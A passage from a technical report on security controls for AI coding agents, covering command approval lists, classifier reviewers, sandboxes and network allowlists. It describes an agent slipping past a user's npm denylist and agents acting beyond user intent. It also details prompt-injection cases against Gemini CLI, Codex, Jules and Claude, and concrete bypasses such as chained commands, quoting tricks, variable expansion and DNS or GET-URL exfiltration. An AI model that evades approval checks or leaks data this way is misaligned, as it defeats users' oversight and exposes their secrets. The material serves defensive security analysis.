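| nslookup, dig, host | Look up names in DNS | No | Yes, through DNS |
| curl | Request a web address | Yes, if told to save the reply | Yes |
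| npm install | Install software packages | Yes | Yes |

These answers apply when the files are on a local disk and each command runs by itself. A shell can send a command's output to a file or another program, so even `cat` can overwrite a file when it is part of a longer command line.

A list that approves commands based only on whether they make local changes will include both cat and ping, since neither can damage a file. An attacker can then use cat to read a secret and ping to send it out, without the user being asked about either command. Removing cat from the list would make the agent tiresome to use, because it reads files all the time. It needs ping much less often, so asking the user to approve ping is only a small inconvenience.

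How much a network command can leak also depends on which parts of it the agent may choose. If an approval rule allows ping only to one fixed address, the command reveals little more than that it ran, but if the agent can choose any address, it can write a message into the hostname. Claude Code's list allowed any hostname, so an entry meant for checking connections also let the agent send short messages to anyone with a domain.

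A broader definition of "read-only" doesn't necessarily solve this. The tool safe-chains approves commands for coding agents, and its *Security* documentation defines "read-only" to exclude commands that modify external systems or local files. But a DNS lookup sends a name to the server that answers it and need not modify anything there. The documentation says the tool does not prevent the disclosure of information, such as the reading of sensitive files.

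The same confusion can arise with tools that don't use the shell. Lee and colleagues found an agent that never asked for approval before using its built-in tool for fetching web pages. The address it requests can contain private data, so fetching a page can send data out as well as read it. Another agent always asked before using its own fetch tool, but let extensions decide whether their tools needed approval. A web search extension from Microsoft did not require it. Of the ten most-installed VS Code extensions that offered tools to agents, seven let the agent use those tools without approval.

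OpenAI's later rules for Codex treat file changes and network access separately. According to OpenAI, Codex asks before it edits files outside the project folder and before it runs a command that needs the network. Under the second rule, ping requires approval even though it changes no files.

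## Command approval rules since mid-2025

Anthropic and Amazon closed their DNS leaks by making their agents ask for approval before running ping and similar commands. That helps only if the agent detects these commands in a line of shell text. A single line can hold several commands or build new ones as it runs, and from July 2025 researchers reported a series of agents that misread such lines.

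Agents decide whether to ask in four main ways, and most products combine some of them:

- Prefix matching compares the start of the line, often just the first word, with an approval list.
- Parsing splits the line into its separate commands, as the shell will do, and looks up each one.
- Argument checking also examines the options and file names that follow each command.
- Classification leaves the decision to a language model, which judges what the action would do and whether the user wanted it.

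Prefix matching is the simplest of these and the easiest to get around. Suppose a user has approved ls and find. An agent that checks only the first word would run all of these harmless lines without asking:

| Line | What else runs |
|---|---|
| `ls && date` | date, after ls has finished |
| `ls "$(date)"` | date, before ls, because the shell replaces the part in brackets with date's output |
| `find . -name notes.txt -exec wc -l {} +` | wc, which find starts for the files it has found |

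In these examples, `date` only prints the date and `wc` only counts lines, but any other program could take their place, including one that sends data out. Parsing would reveal `date` in the first two lines but wouldn't help with the third, which the shell treats as a single `find` command with some options. Catching the third requires checking the arguments to `find`, which Amazon Q didn't do.

### A chained command in Gemini CLI

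Google released Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, on June 25, 2025. According to SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration*, it normally asked before running any shell command, but users could approve a command for the rest of the session. Two days after the release, the security company Tracebit reported a way to abuse that approval.

Tracebit hid instructions in a project's README file, inside the text of the GNU General Public License. An experienced programmer would recognise the licence and stop reading, but Gemini would read the whole file. The instructions made Gemini ask to run grep to find the setup steps. Many users would approve grep for the whole session, since one search is often not enough. Gemini's next command line also began with grep, but included a second command that sent the user's environment variables to a remote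 server. Gemini CLI treated the whole line as grep and ran it without asking.

The user would probably not have noticed afterwards either. Gemini CLI displayed the commands it ran, but Tracebit found that a long string of spaces could push the second command out of view.

The main error was matching only the prefix of a chained command such as `ls && date`. Google first rated the report P2 for priority and S4 for severity, then raised it to P1 and S1 on July 23 and released a fix, version 0.1.14, two days later. The fixed version shows the whole line and prompts the user about the additional programs in it. By then several other people had found the matching flaw independently, so it can't have been very hard to find.

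Google told Tracebit that its security model centred on sandboxing and that users without a sandbox see a persistent red warning. But Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default. Tracebit also tested Codex and Claude Code, which did not appear vulnerable. It attributed this to more robust parsing and models that were harder to fool.

### Eight flaws in Claude Code's read-only rules

Claude Code's parsing still had gaps. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways to make it run any command without approval. RyotaK, an engineer at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, started investigating after Claude Code unexpectedly ran a command without asking.

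The built-in approval list included echo, sort, the text editor sed and man, which displays manual pages. For each command, Claude Code had a regular expression, a pattern that the line had to fit. Many of these patterns worked by ruling out options that Anthropic knew to be dangerous. In effect, the approval list contained a series of denylists, which forbid certain things and let everything else through. The flaws fall into several classes:

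| Error | Command | What the pattern missed |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten option | man, sort, history | Options that start another program or write text to a file |
| Abbreviated option | git | Git accepts shortened option names, but the pattern blocked only the full name |
| Command inside an argument | sed | sed's own editing language can run shell commands |
| Misread argument | xargs, ripgrep | The pattern mistook a program's name for an option's value, or several words for one |
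| Variable expansion | echo | The shell can assemble a command from variables and run it |

The ripgrep and echo flaws arose because the pattern checked the line before the shell processed it. The shell replaces variables with their values, so one word in the original text can become several words or even a command. With xargs, the words stayed the same, but the pattern was written as if every option takes a value, and some don't.

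In version 1.0.93, Anthropic fixed the flaws by specifying what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. An option that nobody anticipated should now trigger a request for the user's approval. *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10 under the newer version of the standard scoring system and 9.8 under the older one.

The flaws also weakened the earlier protection against leaks through ping. An attacker who could use echo to start another program could run ping, or a program that sends far more data than fits in a hostname.

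### Cursor's denylist and approval list

By default, the AI code editor Cursor asked for approval before running each terminal command. Users could instead turn on an auto-run mode, with either a denylist of commands that still required approval or an allowlist of commands that did not.

The denylist could fail without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a user of Cursor 1.2.1 describes putting npm on the list because the agent kept starting their server against their wishes. The agent then set an environment variable before the npm command, so the line no longer began with npm, and Cursor ran it.

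Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025) describes four ways an agent could deliberately get past the denylist. It could encode a forbidden command, run it in a subshell (a second shell started by the first), or save it in a script and run the script. It could also put quotation marks inside the command's name, since the shell removes them before looking for the program. The agent could add any number of quotation marks, so a user could never list every spelling.

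Cursor first replied that a careful user would have put the shells on the denylist. That might have stopped the encoded commands and subshells, but adding quotation marks would have got the shells' names past the denylist as well. Cursor later said it would withdraw the denylist in version 1.3, and a Backslash Security post has since confirmed that it did.

An approval list fails more safely because the agent asks about anything it doesn't recognise, but Cursor's list could still be bypassed. Before version 1.3, an approved command could contain a second one through substitution, as in `ls "$(date)"`, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025). In versions from 1.3.4, a second command could escape the check through brace expansion, which turns a compact list into separate words, according to HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025). HiddenLayer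 reported this flaw on July 29, 2025, and version 2.0 fixed it more than three months later.

*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that Cursor trusted shell built-ins, commands that the shell carries out itself, even when the approval list was empty. Some built-ins set environment variables, which can change how other programs behave. Git, for example, uses a variable to choose the program that displays its output. An attacker could change that variable without the user being asked, and a later, ordinary git command would then start a program of the attacker's choice. The user would see only the git command, whose text was harmless, so better parsing of that command would not have solved the problem. Other uses of built-ins could run code immediately, without needing an approved command to trigger it.

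Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, reported this in August 2025. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), Cursor called it a systemic issue and fixed it in version 2.3. The record also includes a CISA assessment that found no known exploitation. Cursor now prompts the user about any command its parser cannot classify.

RyotaK recommends approving known-safe forms of commands rather than blocking dangerous ones, while Lisichkin would drop approval lists and let agents run any command in an isolated environment. Approving known-safe forms works reasonably well for commands that only print or search, but it helps much less when an agent runs a project's own code, such as its tests. Cursor's experience therefore favours isolation, and the company told HiddenLayer that the approval list was "best-effort, not a security boundary".

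### How much a careful check has to cover

Claude Code's rules as of October 2026 show how complicated checking the text of commands has become. According to Anthropic, Claude Code splits a line wherever an operator joins two commands, and runs the line without asking the user only if every part qualifies. It ignores certain wrappers when checking a command, such as timeout, which runs another command for a limited time. Even if the user has approved find in general, Claude Code still asks about options that delete files or start programs. It also asks when it can't parse a line or when the line is longer than 10,000 characters.

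On Windows, even a read-only command such as cat needs approval if it names a file on another computer, because opening that file can send the user's Windows credentials to that computer.

Rules that users write themselves are easy to get wrong. A rule that approves curl only when a GitHub address directly follows it doesn't match if an option comes before the address or if the address is in a variable. If an approval rule fails to match, the user has to answer an extra question, but if a rule that forbids a command fails to match, the command can run. For example, a rule against `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns, in its instructions for making Claude Code ask before each push, that this form also bypasses that rule.

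Claude Code reduces this risk by applying prohibitions more broadly than approvals. A rule forbidding npm still applies when a line sets an unfamiliar environment variable before npm, while a rule approving npm does not. A rule forbidding npm would have stopped the agent from starting the Cursor user's server.

### Approval fatigue

Closing these gaps usually requires more approval prompts, and people stop reading the prompts when nearly all of them are for harmless commands. This approval fatigue would explain why so few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. It also leads users to turn the prompts off.

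By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that approved some shell commands, according to Anthropic. The company reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had approved interpreters such as Python. It considers the two nearly equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can, including looking up a name in DNS. The share of users with approval rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had skipped permission checks altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command.

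Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks but only 3% of its permission requests. Perhaps they pay more attention to a plan because it is rarer and easier to judge than a shell command. But users also have reason to reject a plan that is safe but unsuitable, so the comparison doesn't prove that they neglect permission requests.

Fewer approval requests could make each one more effective, if users read ten a day more carefully than a hundred. Vendors also have a commercial reason to ask less often. OpenAI argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to run curl. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automatic mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although heavy users may have been quicker to adopt it. Asking less often is safe only if another control stops the dangerous commands that users are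 no longer asked to approve.

### Automatic reviewers

In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those in the project without a review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a classifier checks most other actions in up to two stages. The first stage quickly allows or blocks the action and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision.

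The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not the files and web pages that Claude has read. Instructions hidden in a file therefore can't reach the classifier directly. If they lead Claude to try to send the .env file to an outside server, the classifier receives a proposed action that the user never asked for.

This method can catch some tricks that defeat text matching. When Claude writes a command into a script and then runs the script, the classifier can take the script's contents into account, because Claude wrote them during the session. A script that was already in the project is harder to assess, because the classifier receives the command that starts it but not the file.

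Anthropic tested the checks on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted:

| Result | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Synthetic leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Real cases of overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |

Adding the slower check avoided about 810 needless interruptions in the first test but let through about 39 more leaks in the second. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Anthropic says the classifier may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

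Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested it by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. The test included attacks that Anthropic had not seen, so the improvement was not limited to known examples.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may work on different things, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap. Still, together with the experiment on testers, the comparison is good evidence that the classifier is safer than permission requests as most people use them.

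### Reviewing requests to leave the sandbox

Codex relies less on interpreting commands because its default sandbox has no network access. The operating system blocks connections even if Codex misparses a command, and the agent must request approval to connect.

OpenAI's Auto-review can handle those requests in place of the user. OpenAI says it does not review routine actions inside the sandbox. As of June 2026, users had to turn it on, and OpenAI turns it on for its own staff. According to OpenAI, the reviewer is a separate Codex agent that can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions and must refuse critical ones. It can allow a high-risk action only if there is sufficient evidence that the user authorised the action. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

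A parsing mistake is less serious in this arrangement because a misread command still has no network access. A reviewer's mistake matters more because approval may let the command run outside the sandbox.

Claude Code can also combine the two controls if the user turns on its sandbox. In auto mode, sandboxed commands have no network access by default. Claude has to list the hosts a command needs, and the classifier checks them together with the command. If the classifier approves the request, Claude Code opens access to those hosts for that command only.

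Cursor has moved in the same direction. In November 2025 it recommended its macOS sandbox to HiddenLayer and said it was working on Linux and Windows versions. In 2026 a reply to rsb in the Cursor forum thread *Bash expansion attacks by agents* recommended the sandbox together with a mode that automatically reviews commands and asks about risky ones.

### Default settings compared

The defaults below for Claude Code and Codex CLI come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation. Those for Gemini CLI and Cursor date from the time of the disclosures.

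| | Claude Code, Manual mode (November 2026) | Claude Code, auto mode (November 2026) | Codex CLI (June 2026) | Gemini CLI (July 2025) | Cursor (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without asking | Reading project files; read-only commands such as ls and cat | The same, plus edits to project files and actions the classifier allows | Reading files; edits and commands in the project folder, without network access | No shell commands | No terminal commands |
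| curl and wget | Asks | Classifier decides; normally allows requests that only read | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| ping and DNS tools | Asks | Classifier decides | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Package managers | Asks | Classifier decides; normally allows packages listed in the project's files | Asks if they need the network | Asks | Asks |
| git push | Asks | Classifier decides; normally allows pushes to the project's own repository | Asks | Asks | Asks |
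| "Approve everything" mode | Removes almost all questions | Removes the classifier as well | Removes the questions and the sandbox | Removes the questions | Skips all safety checks (January 2026) |

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, with a few exceptions such as organisations that use its configuration for health data. Amazon Q Developer has required user approval to run ping and dig since its July 2025 fix.

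Anthropic's published rules for the classifier mention web requests, package installs and pushes, but have no separate entry for ordinary DNS lookups. A lookup that carries an API key should fall under the general rule against sending sensitive data to outside servers. However, the classifier must detect the secret in the hostname to apply that rule, which may be difficult if the agent has encoded it.

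The "approve everything" modes differ in how much protection they leave. Codex users can turn off approval requests but keep the sandbox, which still blocks network access for commands. The `--yolo` option removes both. Claude Code's corresponding mode, `bypassPermissions`, still applies any rules the user has written to forbid a command or require approval for it. Claude Code also normally asks for approval before a command that would delete the home directory or another critical folder, but it has no comparable built-in prompt for a command that sends private data to a stranger.

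Anthropic recommends `bypassPermissions` only for isolated environments, such as containers without internet access. In August 2026 it reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in this mode, but it did not report how many of those sessions ran in isolated environments.

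## Internet access settings for cloud-hosted coding agents

Most large vendors released cloud-hosted coding agents in 2025. These agents work unattended, so there may be nobody to answer an approval request. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, the company's cloud agents run every terminal command automatically, while its ordinary agent asks first. Cursor warns that an attacker could use this to trick a cloud agent into uploading code to a malicious website.

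A person usually reviews the work once the agent submits it. The review can keep bad code out of the project, but any leak will already have happened. Network settings therefore mostly determine what an unattended agent can send out.

Cursor's *Security overview* argues that the risk from cloud agents is different from that of local ones but no worse, since a laptop usually has full internet access and an isolated machine can have much less. A hijacked cloud agent is also limited to repositories that the developer could already access. But the argument depends on someone restricting the machine's internet access, which Cursor leaves open by default.

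### One task from clone to pull request

Codex has the clearest division between preparing a project and letting the agent work on it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the network settings, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Environments*, explains what happens to passwords and keys. With the default settings, a task runs as follows:

1. Codex clones the repository, which means copying it into a container. This needs a connection to the server that hosts the code, but none of the project's own code has run yet.
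2. In the setup phase, a script installs the software the project depends on. The script has full internet access and can read the secrets that the user has configured.
3. In the agent phase, the language model takes over. Codex has by now removed the secrets and turned off internet access. Ordinary environment variables remain available until the task ends.
4. Codex returns its changes, often as a draft pull request, for the user to review. The secrets remain unavailable.

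The model can read hostile text in the third step, when it has neither the secrets nor a network connection. This keeps Willison's three conditions for a leak from occurring together, even if the model fails to recognise an attack.

The setup phase has no such protection. If a dependency is malicious, its installation script can run with access to the secrets and an open network, as Birsan's packages did inside company build systems.

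Secrets can also accidentally remain after the setup phase. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a programmer needed a GitHub token to download private dependencies, and their setup script put it in git's global configuration. Git saves that configuration in a file, so removing the secret from the environment would not remove the copy on disk. A script that does this should delete the file before it finishes.

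In Claude Code on the web, Anthropic runs the setup script before it sets the environment variables, so the script can't read any secrets stored in them, but any command Claude runs later can. The setup script uses the same network setting as the agent, so installation fails if the user turns the network off.

Cursor has a separate type of secret that only the container build can read, which suits a password for a private package registry. According to Google's *Use Environment Variables In Jules* (2025), environment variables that the user has enabled in its agent Jules stay available for the whole task.

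Setup may not run again for every task. Anthropic saves a copy of the disk after setup and reuses it for about seven days. Jules also starts later tasks from a saved copy, according to Google's *Environment setup*. This saves time, but a harmful program installed during setup would still be there in later tasks that use the same copy.

### Default settings compared

The table gives the settings as they appeared in the vendors' documentation on the dates shown. The entries on secrets are from May 2026 for Codex, February 2026 for Copilot and October 2025 for Jules. "Not mentioned" means that the vendor's pages on network settings (for Jules, Google's general FAQ) do not mention the item.

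| Agent | Default access for the agent | Preset allowlist | Limit on HTTP methods | DNS lookups | Secrets | Risk the vendor admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (September 2026) | Off | Optional, 71 domains | Optional: GET, HEAD and OPTIONS only | Not mentioned | Removed before the agent starts | Prompt injection can leak code and secrets |
| GitHub Copilot (August 2026) | Allowlist | On | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only those added to Copilot's own environment | Sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall |
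| Claude Code on the web (November 2026) | Allowlist | On | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; logged in July 2026 | Variables readable; "network secrets" kept outside the machine | Data may leave through Anthropic's API even with the network off |
| Jules (July 2026) | Open | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Enabled variables readable throughout | Packages and commands could compromise data |
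| Cursor (September 2026) | Open | Optional | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Some hidden from the model but still readable by programs | Prompt injection can make the agent upload code |
| Devin (November 2026) | Open unless an administrator restricts it | None; administrators write their own | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | May hold a GitHub token, which administrators can remove | Customers must enforce the network policy on their own machines |

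Only Codex starts with no internet access. When OpenAI first made access optional in June 2025, leaving it off by default and offering a domain allowlist looked sensible to Willison.

GitHub also restricted Copilot's internet access from early on. In July 2025, while the agent was still in preview, GitHub (2025) let repository administrators allow more hosts, turn off the recommended list or disable the firewall. GitHub added company-wide controls in April 2026, according to its *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). A company can now stop individual repositories from loosening the rules, although by default each repository's administrators still decide.

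Google warns Jules users but gives them no filter for the agent's internet access. Its *FAQ* describes a virtual machine with internet access and tells users that they are responsible for the code they run. Superconductor, a competitor, claimed in May 2026 that Jules users could not control which domains the agent could reach. Superconductor has an interest in making this claim, but nothing in the FAQ contradicts it.

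### What the preset allowlists let through

Preset lists spare users the work of finding the domains a build needs, which OpenAI notes can take some trial and error. The lists also have to suit many kinds of project, so they include cloud platforms where anyone can rent space.

Cursor's agents upload screenshots and videos to one address on Amazon's S3 storage service, and Cursor tells users with an allowlist to add exactly that address. It warns that a wildcard covering the whole Amazon region would let a hijacked agent send data to any customer's storage there, including an attacker's.

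Anthropic's default list for Claude Code is much wider than the entry Cursor warns against. It contains `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers that region and all other S3 storage under the same domain, and `*.googleapis.com`, the domain of Google's cloud services. Users can clear the "Allow package managers" box and list exact hosts, but they then have to find every host the build needs. The lists also include package registries and code hosts that accept uploads from any account holder.

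A filter can be more precise if it checks more than the domain. After the attack in which Claude Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's Anthropic account, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the token issued to the agent's virtual machine, according to InfoQ (2026). The agent could still reach Anthropic's servers, but an attacker's key no longer worked. This is practical for a vendor's own service but would be harder to arrange with every company on a list of allowed package servers and cloud platforms.

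GitHub's firewall lets an administrator allow a whole domain, including its subdomains, or a web address with a particular path. With a path rule, the administrator could allow one project's folder on a company package server and block the others.

### Keeping secrets out of the machine

A secret is safest if the agent's machine never holds it. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* told users not to add credentials because Claude Code's cloud version had no place to store them safely. By November Anthropic had introduced network secrets. When a program in the virtual machine sends a request to a host the user has listed, Anthropic's proxy adds the key after the request leaves the machine. A hijacked agent can't copy the key because programs in the machine can use it without being able to read it.

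This does not stop the agent from misusing the service while the task runs. Adding a network secret also makes its hosts reachable, with a few exceptions, even if the environment's network setting would block them. For example, a user who stores a key for a file-sharing service also allows the agent to connect to that service.

Cursor's "runtime secrets" offer less protection. Cursor replaces their values with a placeholder in the conversation and in the agent's tool results, but still loads them as environment variables. A program that the agent starts could therefore send a value to an outside server without the value appearing in the conversation. Cursor recommends short-lived tokens for access to cloud services, which limits how long a stolen token can be used.

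### GitHub's agent firewall and other exceptions

Copilot's firewall does not cover everything that runs during a task. GitHub lists three limitations:

- The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. It does not cover setup steps or servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.
- It works only inside the GitHub Actions environment where Copilot normally runs.
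- A sophisticated attack may get past it.

An MCP server that fetches web pages could pass any data it receives from the agent to a domain that the firewall blocks. A program left running from the setup steps might do the same if the agent can send it requests. GitHub says the firewall covers common scenarios but is not a comprehensive security solution.

When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command responsible. This helps teams spot an attack, but if the command contains a secret, the warning might repeat it where everyone with access to the repository can read it. A team that sees this warning should check it for secrets before assuming the attempt failed.

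Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* describes further limits on Copilot. The agent can reach only the repository it is working on, can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`, and receives none of the repository's ordinary Actions secrets. These limits reduce what an attacker can steal if the firewall fails.

Other vendors also leave some traffic outside their allowlists. Claude Code's connections to GitHub go through a separate proxy, and its MCP connectors go through Anthropic's servers. Both still work when the user has turned off the session's network access. Claude Code can also still connect to Anthropic's API, which it needs to run the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave the machine through that connection.

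In Cursor's strictest mode, agents can still reach Cursor's services and code repository hosts. Cognition, which makes Devin, automatically allows the proxy that connects Devin to its repositories, and it manages MCP access separately from the network policy. An agent needs some outbound connection to return its work, so "no internet access" rarely means that no data can leave.

A change of settings may also take time to apply. Anthropic says that existing Claude Code sessions apply a new network setting within about a minute to traffic that goes through the allowlist. A running Devin session keeps its old policy until it restarts or next sleeps and wakes, so tightening the policy won't immediately stop a leak from that session.

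### What happens to DNS lookups

A domain allowlist may not cover DNS lookups, and none of the six vendors' pages on these settings explains whether the agent's machine can look up a name that is not on the list.

Anthropic came closest to addressing DNS lookups in July 2026, when its documentation mentioned "a DNS-level audit trail of requested hostnames". An audit trail records lookups but doesn't block them. The November documentation no longer mentions it, and Anthropic may have removed the feature or only the sentence. The documentation still says that all outbound internet traffic passes through an HTTP and HTTPS proxy, which leaves unclear what happens to a lookup that a program sends straight to a resolver.

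Cognition says Devin's network policy applies to all network access, including shell commands and package installs. That wording would include DNS, but the policy lists destinations, and the only one a DNS leak has to contact directly is the resolver.

In *Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user tried to ping google.com and got the message "Network is unreachable". Another user suggested that Codex might not allow ping because ping doesn't use HTTP. The message is slight evidence that the DNS lookup worked even though the ping failed, because ping on Linux normally prints a different error when it can't find an address for the name.

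This is weak evidence because the user may not have turned on internet access for the agent, and the address could have come from a resolver that doesn't forward queries to outside servers. A company that depends on one of these allowlists should test DNS lookups separately, using a domain whose authoritative name server it controls.

### Why a GET-only rule can still leak

A program making a web request over HTTP normally uses the GET method to fetch a page and the POST method to submit data. Codex lets users block every method except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for retrieving information.

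This rule would stop OpenAI's example of an attack, in which a GitHub issue describes a supposed bug and includes a request for the agent to run a command that reproduces it. The command actually sends the project's latest commit to an outside server using POST. Blocking POST also stops most ordinary file uploads.

Every GET request contains the address of the page it asks for. If a program requests example.com/blue, the server receives the word "blue", whether or not it has a page with that name. An attacker could replace "blue" with an encoded API key and read it in the server's log. Web addresses can often be thousands of characters long, so one request can carry far more data than a DNS name can.

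Stopping the agent from making up addresses would help, but it could still leak information through its choice of existing links. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Instructions on a website directed Claude to find its user's profile by following alphabetical links one letter at a time. The attackers learned the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of page requests. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to notice. Anthropic fixed this by preventing the tool from following links in the pages it had fetched.

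Each choice among 26 equally likely links carries about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). A 40-byte key contains 320 bits, so it would take 69 requests to send. This is slower than putting the key in an address, but an unattended agent could do it in minutes.

A GET-only rule can also break legitimate work. Git uses POST even when it downloads a repository over HTTPS from a modern code host, so an agent may be unable to install dependencies directly from git.

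The list of permitted domains matters more than the permitted HTTP methods. If an agent puts a key in a URL on a package registry, the registry's operator may log it, but an attacker normally can't read that log. The same kind of request leaks the key to an attacker if the permitted domain includes a server the attacker runs.

### The August 2025 tests

Rehberger found such a domain on Codex's preset list. His August 2025 series tested several cloud agents. According to Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), one of its aims was to draw attention to vendors that do not respond to reports.

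Codex's "Common Dependencies" list had 71 domains, including azure.com. Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service can rent a virtual machine and give it a name ending in cloudapp.azure.com, which Codex accepted because it fell under azure.com. According to Embrace the Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, Rehberger set up such a machine, planted instructions in a GitHub issue, and then asked Codex to investigate the issue.

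The instructions described a program as a tool for finding connection errors. Codex downloaded it, made it executable and ran it. The program connected to Rehberger's machine and gave him a command line inside the container, where he could inspect the environment variables. An attacker could also have copied the source code or used the container's computing power.

Rehberger reported this to OpenAI on June 10, 2025, and OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day. There is a case for that decision, since internet access was off by default and OpenAI warned that turning it on could expose code and secrets to prompt injection. A user who enabled it had accepted some risk.

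However, someone who selects a list called "Common Dependencies" would reasonably expect it to allow access to software suppliers, not to any machine that a stranger has rented from Microsoft. Removing azure.com, or replacing it with the few addresses that builds need, would have closed this route while leaving internet access optional. OpenAI's documentation asked for feedback on the list, which Rehberger's report provided.

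More than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese edition of its documentation, still listed azure.com and had the same number of domains. The security company PromptArmor reports that attacks researchers have demonstrated through the preset list are still possible. Internet access is off by default, which protects users who leave it off, but turning on the preset list still exposes them.

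Willison lists two data-theft attacks on Jules that Rehberger published on August 13. One used Jules's tool for viewing websites, and the other used Markdown images. When a chat interface displays an image from another site, it requests the image from its address, and an attacker can have the agent put private data in that address. The request may come from the user's browser instead of the agent's virtual machine, so restricting the machine's internet access would not necessarily stop it. Dunateo (2025), in *CyberNews*, also lists an attack that took control of a Jules agent.

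Two days later Rehberger showed that Jules would follow instructions the user couldn't see. Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a GitHub issue that appeared to ask only for a harmless code comment but also contained invisible Unicode characters, which Google's Gemini models could read as text. Jules made a plan, approved it automatically, added an extra function and ran the code. Anyone who expanded the steps of the plan could see the effects of the hidden text.

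Google accepted a report about invisible text in its models in February 2024. Rehberger reported the effect on Jules in May 2025 and found no fix when he published in August. Google had asked to see his articles in advance but had not given him an update by then. According to Microsoft, GitHub counters the same trick by filtering hidden characters before Copilot reads an issue. The filter removes instructions that even a careful reader couldn't notice, but it doesn't stop visible ones.

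In July 2026, Google's FAQ still described a machine with internet access and called Jules a public beta. Rehberger wrote that Jules had left beta in August 2025, so parts of the FAQ may be out of date. The FAQ gives no assurance that the August 2025 leaks are closed.

Dunateo lists findings that Devin can leak secrets through prompt injection and expose a port to the internet. An exposed port lets an outsider connect to a program on the agent's machine, for example to download files. Cognition's current documentation does not discuss these findings. Devin's security profiles can now block outbound connections to unlisted destinations, which would make many leaks harder. But the profiles are optional, and restricting outbound connections may not prevent an outsider from connecting to an exposed port.

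### When a build needs the network

Vendors leave networks open partly because software projects often need to download dependencies. In the forum thread on Codex secrets, the programmer's Go project could not download its dependencies during the agent phase. Package installation also fails when Claude Code's network is turned off. Even an allowlist can cause problems, because Bun, a tool for running JavaScript and installing packages, does not work properly with Anthropic's proxy.

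A setup phase solves much of this for dependencies that the project already lists. It helps less when the task is to add or update a library, because the agent may not know which package it needs until it starts work. Codex users can add a maintenance script that updates dependencies when Codex reuses a saved container, but that script also runs before the agent starts.

When a network policy blocks a server, Devin can ask the user for access, and approval allows that server for the current session. A domain name is probably easier for the user to judge than a complicated command, but a hijacked agent could ask for an attacker's domain and give a plausible reason. Companies can limit this risk with a mandatory profile, which prevents users from approving any destination outside the company's list.

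Cognition also lets administrators set a looser network policy for builds than for the agent. This keeps package servers available during setup without leaving them open for the rest of the task. During the build, the looser policy replaces even a mandatory session policy, so a malicious package may get more network access at that stage than the agent ever does.

For most private projects, Codex's default seems the best starting point. Users install what the agent needs during setup, then run it without internet access and add exact hosts when a task requires them. A missing host usually causes a visible error, and GitHub's firewall reports which address it blocked, but the owner of a stolen key may see no error and find out only when someone uses it.

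## Package installs and git pushes as ways out

Most builds need a package registry, and most coding tasks involve pulling code from a git host such as GitHub and pushing changes back, so vendors include both on their preset domain allowlists. Both accept uploads from anyone with an account, so a hijacked agent can send data to an attacker without contacting a blocked domain.

A domain rule can't prevent this because it checks only the host, such as registry.npmjs.org. When a program opens an encrypted connection through a proxy, it gives the host first, then sends the path, HTTP method and account token encrypted. npm, the main JavaScript registry, uses the same host for installing and publishing packages, so a proxy that checks only the host can tell the two apart only by how much data goes each way. GitHub likewise uses github.com for downloads and uploads, regardless of who owns the repository.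 PyPI, the main Python registry, accepts uploads at a separate host, upload.pypi.org, so an allowlist of exact hostnames can block uploads by omitting it.

### What a package tool can send

To install a package, a tool requests the list of versions from the registry and then downloads one. These requests reveal which software a project uses. They can also reveal the names of a company's internal packages. Birsan exploited such names in 2021.

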